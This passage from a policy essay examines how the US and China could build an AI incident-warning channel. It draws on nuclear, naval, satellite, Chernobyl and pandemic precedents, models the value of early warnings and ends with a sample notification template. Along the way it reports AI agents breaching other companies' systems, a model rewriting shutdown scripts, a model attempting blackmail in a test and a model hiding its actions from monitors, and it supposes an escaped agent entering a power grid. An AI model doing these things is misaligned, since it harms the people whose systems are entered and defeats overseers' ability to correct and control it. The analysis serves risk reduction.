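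Cyber incidents, which are closer to AI failures, led to very few notifications. The American centre has been able to exchange cyber notifications with Russia since 2013 and also exchanges them with a wider group of mostly European countries, yet it recorded only 26 in those six years. New START specified what each side had to report and when. Without such a list, a channel may go unused even if it is always open.

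The centre proved useful on 11 September 2001. The United States was putting its forces on higher alert, which Russian officers might have taken for preparations to attack, and the plane that hit the Pentagon had cut the usual military link to Moscow. The deputy secretary of state instead sent a short message through the centre, explaining that the alert was "not directed at Russia".

Six years earlier, Norwegian scientists had given Russia's foreign ministry timely notice that they would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the officers who ran the early-warning system. When the rocket appeared on their screens, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's nuclear forces on high alert and spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcase used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that a message to the Russian risk reduction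 centre would have reached the right people. That seems likely, since the centre was inside the defence ministry.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a longer test. Russia sent 891 New START notifications that year, up from 677 in 2021. In February 2023 it suspended the treaty and demanded that Washington stop supporting Ukraine's defence. The United States kept sending its own notifications until June, hoping Russia would resume, but it did not. American officials told *Time* that Russia's messages would probably fall to less than 10% of their 2019 level. But both sides continued testing the line and announcing ballistic missile launches. By May 2026, the two countries had no arms control left for the first time since 1972. That month, Alberque, Pomper and colleagues still counted launch notices among the most important tools for reducing the risk of war in *Mitigating Miscalculation*.

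Gottemoeller, a former American arms control official, has reason to think well of the centres, but the paper acknowledges there is little public evidence that they prevented an accidental escalation.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet ships regularly bumped each other, aimed weapons at each other and played chicken on the high seas. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber that had been flying low past an American aircraft carrier crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. The United States had proposed talks on the problem that year, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staff negotiated and needed only two sessions of nine days, which *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* credits to their practical approach. They left out submarine encounters at American insistence.

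Warner, then secretary of the navy, signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It requires captains to keep clear of each other's ships, use agreed signals, avoid simulated attacks and give public notice of dangerous exercises. The two navies also meet every year to review near misses as much as collisions, and the people at these meetings can change how ships behave.

The number of incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, according to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. The U.S.-Soviet agreement may not account for the whole drop. Relations were improving generally, and Richard Nixon was in Moscow for a summit when Warner signed it. David Winkler, a historian of the agreement, attributes the earlier incidents partly to the Vietnam War, which brought the two fleets close together, as the U.S. Naval Institute explains. American forces left Vietnam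 in 1973, so incidents would probably have fallen somewhat even without the agreement.

The counts are also unreliable. Winkler's book lists just over 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972, according to a review in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*. At 40 a year, incidents with the Soviet navy alone would have reached that total within eight years, so the two counts must define an incident differently.

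The agreement's record under pressure is better evidence. In October 1973, when the United States and the Soviet Union backed opposite sides in the Yom Kippur War, nearly 150 of their warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Ten years later, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese searching for the wreckage. The United States protested as the agreement prescribed. According to the American fleet commander, quoted in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016), the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out" if the agreement meant anything, and the Soviets did.

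The Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) did not stop deliberate confrontations. In 1988 Soviet frigates rammed two American warships off Crimea, in waters where Moscow said they had no right to be. In April 2016 a Russian jet flew within an estimated 30 feet of an American destroyer in the Baltic. Two months later the countries reaffirmed the agreement, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief* (2016), and the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019) describes another annual meeting in 2019. In 2012 the navies had toasted the agreement's fortieth anniversary with vodka. Winkler (2022) noticed in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that nobody seemed to be planning anything for the fiftieth.

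### The US–China maritime agreement and the defence telephone link

China and the United States signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in January 1998. It set up regular meetings on safety at sea and in the air, but unlike the Soviet agreement, it did not set detailed rules for captains and pilots. Both countries wanted to avoid accidents as their ships and aircraft met more often off China's coast.

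The first big test came on 1 April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane about 70 miles from the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died. The American plane made an emergency landing, and China held its crew for 11 days. China did not answer American calls on the leaders' hotline, which had been set up in 1998. It had also left American calls unanswered after the bombing of its Belgrade embassy in 1999. An ambassador negotiated the crew's release. The special meeting under the maritime agreement took place in September, five months after the collision.

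Pedrozo, a retired navy captain who advised the American side on the agreement with China, thinks it could not have worked like the Soviet one. Washington and Moscow both wanted their navies to sail wherever they liked, but Beijing wanted the United States to stop all surveillance within 200 nautical miles of China's coast. A rule that made surveillance flights safer would also have made them easier to continue, so China had less reason to want one.

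The agreement also could not bind civilian ships, because it was between navies. Chinese pilots and naval captains behaved more safely after 2001, by Pedrozo's account, but civilian agencies and private vessels took over much of the harassment. In March 2009, two cargo ships working with Chinese government vessels tried to snag the equipment that an American surveillance ship was towing, then stopped directly in front of it.

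Pedrozo opposed a stricter agreement with China because he thought it would flatter China's navy and invite demands for concessions. Godek and Elmgren draw a more hopeful lesson from the same maritime talks, which they propose as a model for AI. They argue that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going if they meet regularly, keep its scope narrow and both get some practical or strategic value from it. The maritime talks did last, but keeping talks going is a lower standard than preventing a collision or helping in the hours after one.

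The defence telephone link between the American and Chinese militaries opened in 2008. It reportedly helped in 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack before the US election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, is said to have told his Chinese counterpart that he would call before any attack. The link needs 48 hours' notice, which was workable in this case because the worry had built up slowly.

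The link did not help in two faster crises. China left it unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and again when an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Elmgren and Koh point out that China never formally suspended the link. But after Pelosi's visit, Beijing cancelled several other military dialogues, including the maritime talks, which resumed only in 2024. Silence was one way Beijing showed its anger, and a link that China can withhold as punishment is likely to fail in the crises it exists for.

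### Satellite collision warnings

The American military tracks objects in orbit, so it often knows before the owners do that two satellites may collide. When it needed to warn China of a possible collision in 2013, it could only fax a number in China and hope somebody read it, according to War on the Rocks' *Renew Space Dialogue with China* (2022). The two governments switched to email the next year and set up a direct link in 2015. SpaceNews reported that China had asked for the warnings to go straight to its satellite operators because the official route took too long.

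For years, almost all the emails went from the United States to China. Payload's *US Urges Open Comms With Beijing in Orbit* quotes the deputy head of US Space Command as saying, "We never get a response." In one case, NASA asked China not to move its satellite while the American one moved, but China moved its satellite anyway. Two satellites that move at the same time to avoid each other can collide, but these two did not.

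China also complained to the United Nations, in December 2021, that satellites from Starlink, the internet service of the American company SpaceX, had twice passed dangerously close to its space station that year. One was expected to come within a kilometre before the station changed course. The United States replied that it had not seen a significant risk of collision and that China had never contacted it. Each government learned the other's view of the danger from a diplomatic note months later.

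On 1 October 2025, China's space agency contacted NASA about a possible satellite collision. A NASA official relayed its message the next day: "We recommend you hold still. We'll do the maneuver." *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision* describes this as the first time China had initiated such contact, and adds that a provision of US law called the Wolf Amendment prevents most direct dealings between NASA and Chinese state bodies.

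Two things had changed. China had begun to deploy large satellite fleets of its own, so it had more to lose. The Space Review's *Opening lines of communications for space safety* leaves open whether that or a sincere interest in safety explains China's new attitude. American officials also wrote common guidelines in 2025 that made one Chinese military institute the main contact, so that Beijing would stop hearing from several American agencies at once. In August they sent companies guidance on when and how to contact the institute themselves, according to Breaking Defense's *New UN forum seeks busting space traffic cooperation barriers* (2026).

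Large gaps remain. In December 2025 a Starlink satellite and one from a Chinese launch came within 200 metres of each other. Beijing Review (2025) reports that SpaceX blamed a lack of coordination before the launch, while the launch company, CAS Space, replied that the close pass came almost 48 hours after its responsibility had ended. SpaceX then thanked CAS Space for engaging, according to Jiemian News' *Chinese operators respond after SpaceX flags satellite close approach*. The same report says that Starlink satellites made about 145,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the first half of 2025, roughly 800 a day. One Chinese satellite was responsible for 1,143 of the year's total, according to Bela's *The Chinese satellites SpaceX says were on collision course with Starlink*.

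China tested part of a space-based weapon in late October 2026, and the Pentagon called China's military development a threat to American security, according to *How China's space weapons could threaten America* (Cook, 2026). This may be a harder test for the collision warnings, but it is too early to know whether it will disrupt them.

### What the lasting arrangements share

The arrangements that lasted best were all in routine use, covered a narrow subject, and dealt with accidents that could harm both sides.

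| Arrangement | Routine use | Scope | Exposure to the danger | Record in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk reduction centres | Tests every two hours and frequent notices | Fixed types of message | Equal | The line survived the Ukraine war; most Russian notices stopped |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | Yearly meetings | Conduct of two navies | Equal | Held in 1973 and 1983 |
| US–China maritime agreement | Regular meetings | Military safety at sea and in the air | Both, but China wanted the American activity to end | Slow in 2001; China cancelled talks in 2022 |
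| US–China defence telephone link | Calls by appointment | Any military matter | Both | Useful in 2020; dormant in 2022 and 2023 |
| Satellite warnings | Emails whenever satellites may collide | Collisions | Unequal at first, now closer | China rarely replied before 2025 |

The satellite warning emails suggest that a country's own exposure to the risk matters most. The emails were routine and narrow in scope for a decade, and China began to answer only once it was deploying large satellite fleets of its own.

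New START is a difficult case because Russia stopped sending the treaty's notifications even though they had all three features. Withholding a report on a bomber's location doesn't immediately endanger Russia, but withholding a launch notice might, because the Americans could mistake a Russian test for an attack. Russia kept sending launch notices. So equal exposure over the long run may not be enough to keep governments sharing information. A government is much less likely to stop during a dispute if stopping could harm it within hours.

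By this standard, some AI warnings look more durable than others. If a Chinese laboratory's agent gets into an American hospital's network, the laboratory has an urgent reason to explain that it was an accident before Washington decides it is an attack, but it has no such reason to describe a near miss that nobody outside the laboratory has noticed. Both countries do at least want to keep building AI, as both navies wanted to keep sailing, but each would also be glad to see the other slow down.

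### Where AI differs

Governments owned the missiles and warships in these cases and usually knew where they were, but companies own the frontier AI models, so governments usually depend on them to report failures. American radar can track a Chinese satellite without China's help, which lets Washington send a warning about it and check the reply. A rival has no similar way to detect an AI failure from outside, such as a model in a Beijing laboratory copying itself to another server.

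Satellites are a partial precedent for dealing with companies, since SpaceX owns most of the active ones. The 2025 guidance shows that Washington can tell private firms how to contact a Chinese military institute about a shared danger. But a company reveals very little about its technology when it shares a satellite's position and next manoeuvre. Even so, an Amazon manager estimated that Amazon had contact details for only half of the roughly 1,500 satellites passing through the orbits it planned to use.

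AI failures also unfold faster than most of the dangers these arrangements dealt with. Operators can often see a close approach in orbit days ahead, and the Norwegian scientists knew their launch date in advance. OpenAI's agents entered and left Hugging Face's systems within a weekend, so a call that needed 48 hours' notice would have taken place near the end of the incident. A line that staff test every two hours would be quick enough for many AI incidents, but only once somebody understands what is happening, which took OpenAI another week.

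The hardest of these differences to deal with is that AI safety information can also reveal how to build more capable systems. A lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful, and a rule about keeping clear of an aircraft carrier doesn't help anyone build one. Some AI warnings are like the locks of 1962. If an engineer advises a rival to make a coding agent ask before it deletes anything, competent people will know how to do that without further detail. Others are more like the locks of the 1990s. To explain how a model learned to hide its actions from its monitors, or how to train that habit out of it, a laboratory might have to describe how it trains its best models.

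## What could a withheld warning cost?

Nobody has measured the harm caused by withholding an AI warning, but there are documented cases of people withholding information about reactor faults and new diseases. This probably made some disasters worse. In other cases a warning arrived and nobody acted on it, a failure that matters just as much for AI.

### From Leningrad to Chernobyl

On the night of 30 November 1975, an operator at the Leningrad nuclear power plant disconnected the wrong generator, and the reactor shut down. Xenon, a by-product that slows the nuclear reaction, built up in the core. The staff were under pressure to produce electricity, so they restarted the reactor by breaking the rules and withdrawing almost all its control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. Power surged in one small part of the core, a fuel channel burst and radioactive material escaped,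 but nobody told the people living nearby.

The reactor was the first of a type called the RBMK, which the Soviet Union was also building at Chernobyl. Chernobyl's engineers badly needed to know that the reaction in an RBMK could speed up as the cooling water turned to steam, and that withdrawing most of the control rods made this worse.

Secrecy between two ministries kept the findings on the 1975 Leningrad accident from the officials responsible for Chernobyl, according to *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024), a history that relies mostly on memoirs. The Leningrad plant belonged to the ministry that made nuclear weapons, and Chernobyl to the energy ministry. The weapons ministry barred energy officials from its investigation and would not let them read the results. A trainee from Chernobyl who came to the Leningrad control room the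 day after the accident could not even see the log. The official explanation was a factory defect in the burst channel.

The investigation did lead to changes, including a rule that operators must keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core. But according to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Chernobyl's operators thought the rule helped them spread power evenly through the core. They did not know that its main purpose was to keep the reactor stable, and people are more likely to break a rule when they don't know what it protects them from.

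In 1983, staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania found another flaw. Each control rod had a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a fully raised rod came down, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core, which sped up the reaction there. An emergency shutdown could therefore briefly raise the power. This time the chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised to correct the design, but he did not, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended. Many people apparently thought the dangerous conditions would never occur.

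Operators running a test at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 had withdrawn nearly all the reactor's control rods. The IAEA's advisers concluded that lowering the rods again was probably a decisive factor in the explosion. Four months after the explosion, Soviet experts at a meeting in Vienna blamed the operators and did not mention that the rods had a design flaw. They first acknowledged the flaw in 1987, after Western analysts had suggested it.

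Openness about Leningrad might have prevented Chernobyl, as Yusov and colleagues think, but the Ignalina warning reached the plants and changed nothing. The IAEA also says that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States, including the need for better operator training. So better information would have helped only if somebody at the plants or the design institute had been willing to spend time and money acting on it.

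### The two days after the explosion

In *Concerning the accident at unit Nº 4 of the Chernobyl AEhS*, Makukhin (1986), the first deputy minister of power, reported the explosion to the Communist Party's Central Committee in Moscow on the day it happened. The fallout reached Sweden on 27 April. At about 10 a.m. on 28 April, workers leaving the Forsmark nuclear plant set off radiation alarms at the gate.

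Swedish defence researchers traced the source to the Soviet Union in about three hours. The mixture of radioactive substances showed that a reactor had failed, and the researchers used the winds to list five possible sites, including Chernobyl, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). The Soviet authorities denied to Sweden's embassy that there had been an accident, the Kyiv Post reports. They admitted it that evening. The official news agency, TASS, claimed that it was the first accident at a Soviet power station (Macau Daily Times' *This Day in History* (2020)), which was untrue.

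The delay probably did little harm in Sweden. Farmers in the south had only just begun to put their cows out to graze, the authorities restricted grazing, and radioactive iodine in dairy milk stayed well below the limit. People closer to Chernobyl suffered far more. Soviet authorities were slow to stop children there from drinking contaminated milk, and by 2005 doctors had diagnosed more than 6,000 thyroid cancers in people who had been under 18 at the time of the accident. Radiation probably caused many of these cancers.

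Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, governments adopted the United Nations' *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986). It requires a country to notify "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, any state that a nuclear accident may physically affect. The country must then supply what it knows about the cause, the radioactive release, the weather and its own protective measures. Each country must keep a contact point available at all times. China signed on the first day, and the convention now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

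The duty to report nuclear accidents covers only those that may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. It would have required Moscow to warn Sweden about Chernobyl in 1986, and perhaps about the Leningrad accident in 1975, since fallout from it reportedly reached Scandinavia. It would not have required anyone to report the flaw in the control rods, which would have been more useful to know before the explosion. An AI agreement with the same limits would require countries to report an escaped agent, but not a test showing that agents can escape.

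A government can also ignore the duty or deny that an accident happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Wind models pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses nuclear fuel. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, matched the ruthenium to spent fuel from a Russian type of civilian reactor and concluded that Mayak was the most likely source. Russia denied it, and none of the 43 countries the IAEA asked reported an accident that could explain the cloud.

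### SARS, COVID-19 and the value of a week

The first known cases of SARS, a severe lung disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002. The Chinese government did not report the outbreak to the World Health Organization until February 2003. That month an infected doctor travelled to Hong Kong and passed the virus to other hotel guests, who carried it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. About 8,000 people worldwide fell ill and 774 died. China broke no international rule by waiting, because the regulations at the time required countries to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

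The International Health Regulations of 2005 replaced that short list with a broader test that can cover new diseases. Governments have 48 hours to assess a worrying event. If it could become an international emergency, they have another 24 hours to notify the WHO. The WHO can also act on unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them.

COVID-19 tested these rules. The WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases from a public notice that health officials in Wuhan posted on 31 December 2019. Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people, and they locked down Wuhan three days later.

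Lai, Ruktanonchai and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China*, estimated what would have happened if China had acted sooner. Their model divided the people of 340 cities into those who could still catch the virus, were incubating it, were infectious, or were no longer infectious, and used mobile phone data to simulate travel between the cities. The researchers then moved travel restrictions, the detection and isolation of cases, and limits on contact to earlier dates.

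| When China acts | Fall in cases | Range for the middle half of simulations | Cities affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the actual dates | None | None | 308 |
| One week earlier | 66% | 50–82% | 192 |
| Two weeks earlier | 86% | 81–90% | 130 |
| Three weeks earlier | 95% | 93–97% | 61 |

Acting one week later would have tripled the number of cases, and acting three weeks later would have multiplied it by 18. Delay has such a large effect because each infected person infects others, so an early outbreak grows by a steady multiple every week.

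Lai and colleagues list several reasons for caution. They based the model on people with symptoms in the first weeks in Wuhan, so it may miss mild infections, and other cities may have differed. Phone data leave out many children. The weather may have contributed to the fall in cases, and the model did not separately measure the effect of masks and hygiene.

These figures also estimate the effect of earlier action, not earlier notice. On 2 January, three weeks before the lockdown, officials knew of only a few dozen cases. Few governments would close a city of 11 million people on that evidence, however quickly they received it. Many other countries waited until March to impose strong measures, even though the WHO had declared an international emergency on 30 January.

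Earlier notice is most valuable when the recipient can act on it immediately and at little expense. Laboratories abroad, for example, could use the COVID-19 virus's genetic sequence to design a test. Chinese authorities published the sequence on 12 January, according to *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission*, but Chinese laboratories had decoded it more than a week earlier. Other countries could have used that time to work on tests without closing anything.

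### Five developers and one failure

Most AI faults don't spread from one laboratory to another as a virus does, so the 66% figure doesn't apply to AI. AI laboratories are more like plants running the same type of reactor, where each may independently repeat an accident that has already happened at another.

Suppose an American laboratory's AI agent escapes from a test environment through a misconfigured permission. Five Chinese developers use a similar set-up, and each has a 2% chance per month of the same accident. All the numbers in this example are assumptions.

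If the developers learn of the danger after six months, they have spent 5 × 6 = 30 developer-months exposed to it. The chance that all of them avoid the accident is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one repeat is about 45%. If they learn of it after two weeks and fix it at once, their exposure is only 2.5 developer-months, and the chance of a repeat is 1 − 0.98^2.5, or about 5%. If the first repeat would cost $1 billion, the early warning reduces the expected loss from about $450 million to about $50 million.

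The benefit shrinks quickly under less favourable assumptions.

| Assumption | Chance of a repeat without an early warning | Chance with a warning after two weeks | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone believes the warning and fixes the fault | 45% | 5% | About 40 |
| There is a 50% chance that all five believe it, and otherwise none do | 45% | 25% | About 20 |
| The fix leaves a quarter of the monthly risk | 45% | 17% | About 28 |
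| The developers would have found the fault themselves after two months | 18% | 5% | About 13 |
| The monthly chance is 0.2%, not 2% | 6% | 0.5% | About 5 |

If each developer decides separately whether to believe the warning, again with a 50% chance, the risk is 27% instead of 25%. So a warning that a suspicious recipient ignores half the time still reduces the risk about half as much as one that everybody believes.

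The chance that developers would find the fault themselves matters more. Laboratories test their own agents and read public reports, so they would find many faults within six months. A warning is most useful when a fault is hard to notice until it causes an accident, as the flaw in the control rods was.

The delays in the example are realistic, even though the 2% is invented. OpenAI published its full account of the Hugging Face breach about three months after its staff saw the first signs. With the same five developers, a three-month delay gives a 26% chance of a repeat.

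The calculation also treats the developers' accidents as independent. If all five used the same faulty software and one event would trigger the fault everywhere, the chance of any accident in six months would be only 11%, but all five developers would have accidents together. The average number of accidents would be the same, but five at once would be much harder to contain.

### When an accident looks like an attack

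An AI accident can also lead to far more harm than it causes directly if the affected country mistakes it for an attack. Xiao argues that a false alarm from an AI system, or an AI agent's unintended intrusion into a network, could easily look deliberate to a rival. When trust is low, a government may have little time or information to tell an accident from an attack, and it may retaliate.

An agent could escape from a laboratory in Beijing and get into the control system of an American power company. The company's engineers would see skilled commands arriving from China at night, but they would not know that the agent was trying to finish a programming test. If officials in Washington assumed that Beijing was preparing to cut the power, they might order an attack on Chinese networks, which Beijing would regard as unprovoked.

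This sequence is plausible, but Xiao puts no probability on it, and no AI accident is publicly known to have started it. The Hugging Face breach shows that the initial confusion is realistic, because nobody knew whose models were responsible until a week after the intrusion. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, its officials would have had that week to draw their own conclusions about who was responsible.

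In 1986, Swedish researchers could tell within hours that the Chernobyl fallout came from a reactor, because its mixture of substances was distinctive. An AI agent's commands, however, can look exactly like a human hacker's, particularly if the agent learned to hack from the same examples as the human.

A rare misreading could still account for most of the expected cost. Suppose one repeat in ten enters an American network and one in 50 of those leads to retaliation. With a 45% chance of a repeat, the chance of retaliation is about 1 in 1,100. If the resulting crisis cost $1 trillion, the expected loss would be about $900 million, twice the loss from the accident itself. But if only one in 5,000 led to retaliation, the expected loss would be $9 million, and nobody has the evidence to choose between the two rates.

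A warning about the permission, sent months earlier, could prevent the accident. Once the agent is inside the power company's network, only a message within hours can keep the Americans from mistaking the accident for an attack. An attacker would also say it was an accident, so Beijing would be more convincing if it helped the Americans shut the agent down.

### What silence about AI has cost so far

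The documented harms are small, and most come from delays inside one company or between allies. OpenAI was slow to give notice of the Medicare breach, which left a known security hole open about a month longer than necessary. Anthropic's delay in telling the Philadelphia police about the false tip probably did little harm, because the tip had been marked as spam. The most serious case is the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI might have prevented if its teams had shared the early signs.

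No public evidence shows that a developer in one bloc has repeated a failure because the other bloc withheld a warning. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, since the reporting rules in both countries could miss such a failure.

There is better evidence that a warning can reach the other bloc and still fail to prevent the problem. DeepSeek's model rewrote shutdown scripts even though Western researchers had already published tests that revealed this kind of fault. DeepSeek may have tried to train the behaviour out and failed, or it may not have tried. The control rod fault at Ignalina also persisted after people knew about it.

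The larger harms, including repeated escapes, damage to hospitals or power grids, and retaliation for an accident, are still projections. The worked example shows how they could arise. Its most important inputs are the monthly chance of a repeat and the time developers would need to find a fault themselves, and only the laboratories could begin to supply those numbers.

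## What would a working incident channel need?

A warning does the most good if it arrives before the rival repeats the accident or mistakes it for an attack. Washington and Beijing have not published a threshold, a staff list or a reply time for the incident channel they agreed on in September, so outside experts still have a chance to shape it. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical fault for an attack. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also calls for a way to define urgent safety concerns.

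### The main proposals

Elmgren and Koh, of the think tank IAPS, suggest that the State Department run the American end with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). This pairing is sensible because the State Department already hosts the nuclear risk reduction centre and CAISI is the government's main contact with frontier developers. In Beijing, either the foreign ministry would work with the internet regulator, the CAC, or the CAC would lead.

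They also propose three tiers, based on the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, to determine when and how the two countries use the channel. The countries can wait for a meeting to report a fault that engineers fixed last month, but they need to report an AI agent loose in a hospital's network without waiting for one.

In the later IAPS report, Godek and Elmgren propose making notification part of a larger standing dialogue. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, both civilian and military. The two governments would phase in the subgroups and review incidents together after they happen.

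In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, Kyle Chan proposes voluntary safety guidelines alongside an emergency hotline and exchanges about misuse. The guidelines are meant to keep criminals from simply switching to whichever country's models have the weakest safeguards.

| | Elmgren and Koh | Godek and Elmgren | Chan | Xiao | MacCarthy and Schonander |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
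| Trigger | Danger to life or property that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Definitions for the dialogue to agree | A live crisis or AI-enabled attack | Major safety incidents, unexpected model behaviour, cyber events, infrastructure failures, vulnerabilities | An extraordinary or urgent development |
| Message | Technical facts | Procedures for the dialogue to agree | Facts that help to show who is responsible | Left open | Mostly testing methods and safeguards |
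| Hosts | State Department and CAISI; foreign ministry and CAC | Appointed representatives, with civilian and military subgroups | Left open | Contact points in the relevant agencies | Senior officials with technical experts |
| Speed | Faster than the defence link's 48 hours | Procedures for the dialogue to agree | During the crisis | Left open | Between scheduled meetings if urgent |
| Routine use | Regular non-emergency exchanges | Regular meetings and information sharing | Samples of attempted misuse | A technical working group | Frequent expert meetings |
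| Left out | Attribution, intelligence, governance disputes, state-backed attacks | Anything beyond a narrow scope | Left open | Left open | Chip controls, access to American models, bargaining |

The proposals differ most on what should trigger use of the channel. Xiao's list includes unexpected behaviour by a frontier model, which could cover a test in which a model attempted blackmail and nobody was harmed, but Elmgren and Koh's definition excludes such a test.

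A short undated brief, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, uses numerical thresholds instead. Governments would report an AI failure that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. An official could apply these tests quickly and without legal advice. But $200,000 is a very low threshold, since a coding agent that deleted one medium-sized company's files could easily cost that much. The thresholds also cover only damage that has already happened, and the most useful warnings often come earlier.

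A reporting rule would work better if it described the situation rather than the damage. For example, the two governments could agree to report whenever an AI agent from one country enters a computer system in the other without permission. New START's list of reportable events, which kept its communication line in frequent use, is a good precedent.

### Voluntary or binding, civilian or military?

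Most of these writers want a voluntary channel. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares it to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that made rivals more transparent to each other. Such a channel would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, so neither has much reason to fear it.

A voluntary channel with a published list of events to report is a better start than a binding duty. A binding duty would make silence somewhat informative. If Beijing had promised to report every escaped agent, an unexplained intrusion with no notice would look less like a Chinese accident. But neither government can report what its companies haven't told it, and a treaty would take much longer to negotiate. A voluntary channel would at least protect the official who sends a notice, because it would be hard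 to accuse someone of giving away secrets by reporting a listed event.

It is less clear whether soldiers or diplomats should run the line. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wants a dedicated military hotline. Jiang fears that one country's defensive AI could respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country would mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Military officers would have to hold back in those minutes. Lawfare gives another military example, in which an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea.

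Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because governments are especially likely to cut military contacts during disputes. Godek and Elmgren would keep both civilian and military channels, and adapt the existing defence channels for military AI in the physical world. That seems right, provided the civilian office passes every notice to military duty officers immediately. In 1995, Norway's notice of a rocket launch reached Russia's foreign ministry but not its radar operators. To help prevent such failures, the American nuclear centre has a State Department director and a serving military officer as deputy.

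Which civilians each side chooses also matters. China's foreign ministry already handles AI through its arms control department, while Washington has no single equivalent. The Asia Society names eight Chinese bodies with a stake in AI risk, including the intelligence and police ministries, and finds that none clearly has the authority to evaluate frontier models. An American notice could therefore reach the right ministry without anyone being clearly responsible for handling it.

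### Who else should take part?

Company experts could help close what Xiao calls the "expertise-authority gap" between laboratories and governments. Godek and Elmgren would include company representatives in a subgroup. The undated brief would have developers from both countries review the reports together. This would bring in the best expertise, but an American laboratory would probably report fewer failures if it knew that its Chinese competitors would read about them. A safer arrangement would have the company write the technical facts and keep an engineer on call while the government sends the message.

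Elmgren and Koh want to limit the channel to the United States and China, because those two countries lead in frontier AI and a third would bring its own agenda. An article in China-US Focus suggests also sending risk notifications through multilateral platforms. The argument for wider membership is that the victims are often in other countries. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents posted about 18,000 messages on a defunct German software wiki in spring 2026. A US–China channel would not have helped the wiki's owner. But adding members would slow urgent messages, and the two governments could publish redacted versions once the danger had passed.

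State-backed attacks are the hardest incidents for the channel to accommodate. Elmgren and Koh would handle clearly adversarial incidents outside the channel if they have been attributed to a state, because arguments over blame could paralyse it. But Chan wants the hotline to help clarify attribution, even during an attack. In the first hours, nobody may know whether an intrusion is an accident, a crime or an operation by a rival's spies. The channel would have to accept incidents of unknown origin and hand a case over once either government formally blames the other. A government could still describe its own failed attack as an accident.

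### A sample notification

Elmgren and Koh suggest building a standard template from existing work, including the OECD's common reporting framework and the AI Incident Database. The OECD's full form is too long for an urgent first message. The shorter form below is filled in for an invented accident in which an American developer's test agents enter the servers of a payroll company in Hangzhou. Times are in UTC.

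| Field | Sample entry | Could it leak capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Real incident, not a drill; first notice | No |
| Time sent and next update | Sunday 06:00; update by 12:00 | No |
| Status | Accidental; cause still under investigation | No |
| Event | AI agents in an American test entered a Hangzhou payroll company's servers | A little: it shows what the agents can do |
| Key times | Entry Friday 18:00; developer understood Sunday 00:00 | No |
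| Signs to look for | Four internet addresses and two account names | A little |
| Containment | Test shut down; copies may be running elsewhere | A little |
| Requested step | Block the addresses and change the passwords | No |
| Method of entry | A flaw in file-sharing software; its maker has the details | **Yes**, if the notice explains the flaw |
| Model and version | Blank in the first notice | **Yes**, if the model is unreleased |
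| Prompts and logs | Blank in the first notice | **Yes**, more than any other field |
| Contact | An engineer on call at all hours | No |

The wording of the status field follows Jiang, who wants governments to be able to say that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The undated brief would also attach a model card, the developer's description of the model. Sharing the card is harmless for a public model but could reveal a good deal about an unreleased one. The Hangzhou company does not need the card, the prompts or the logs to get the agents off its servers. Other developers would need some of those details to prevent the same accident, but they can wait a few days for a version that lawyers and engineers have checked.

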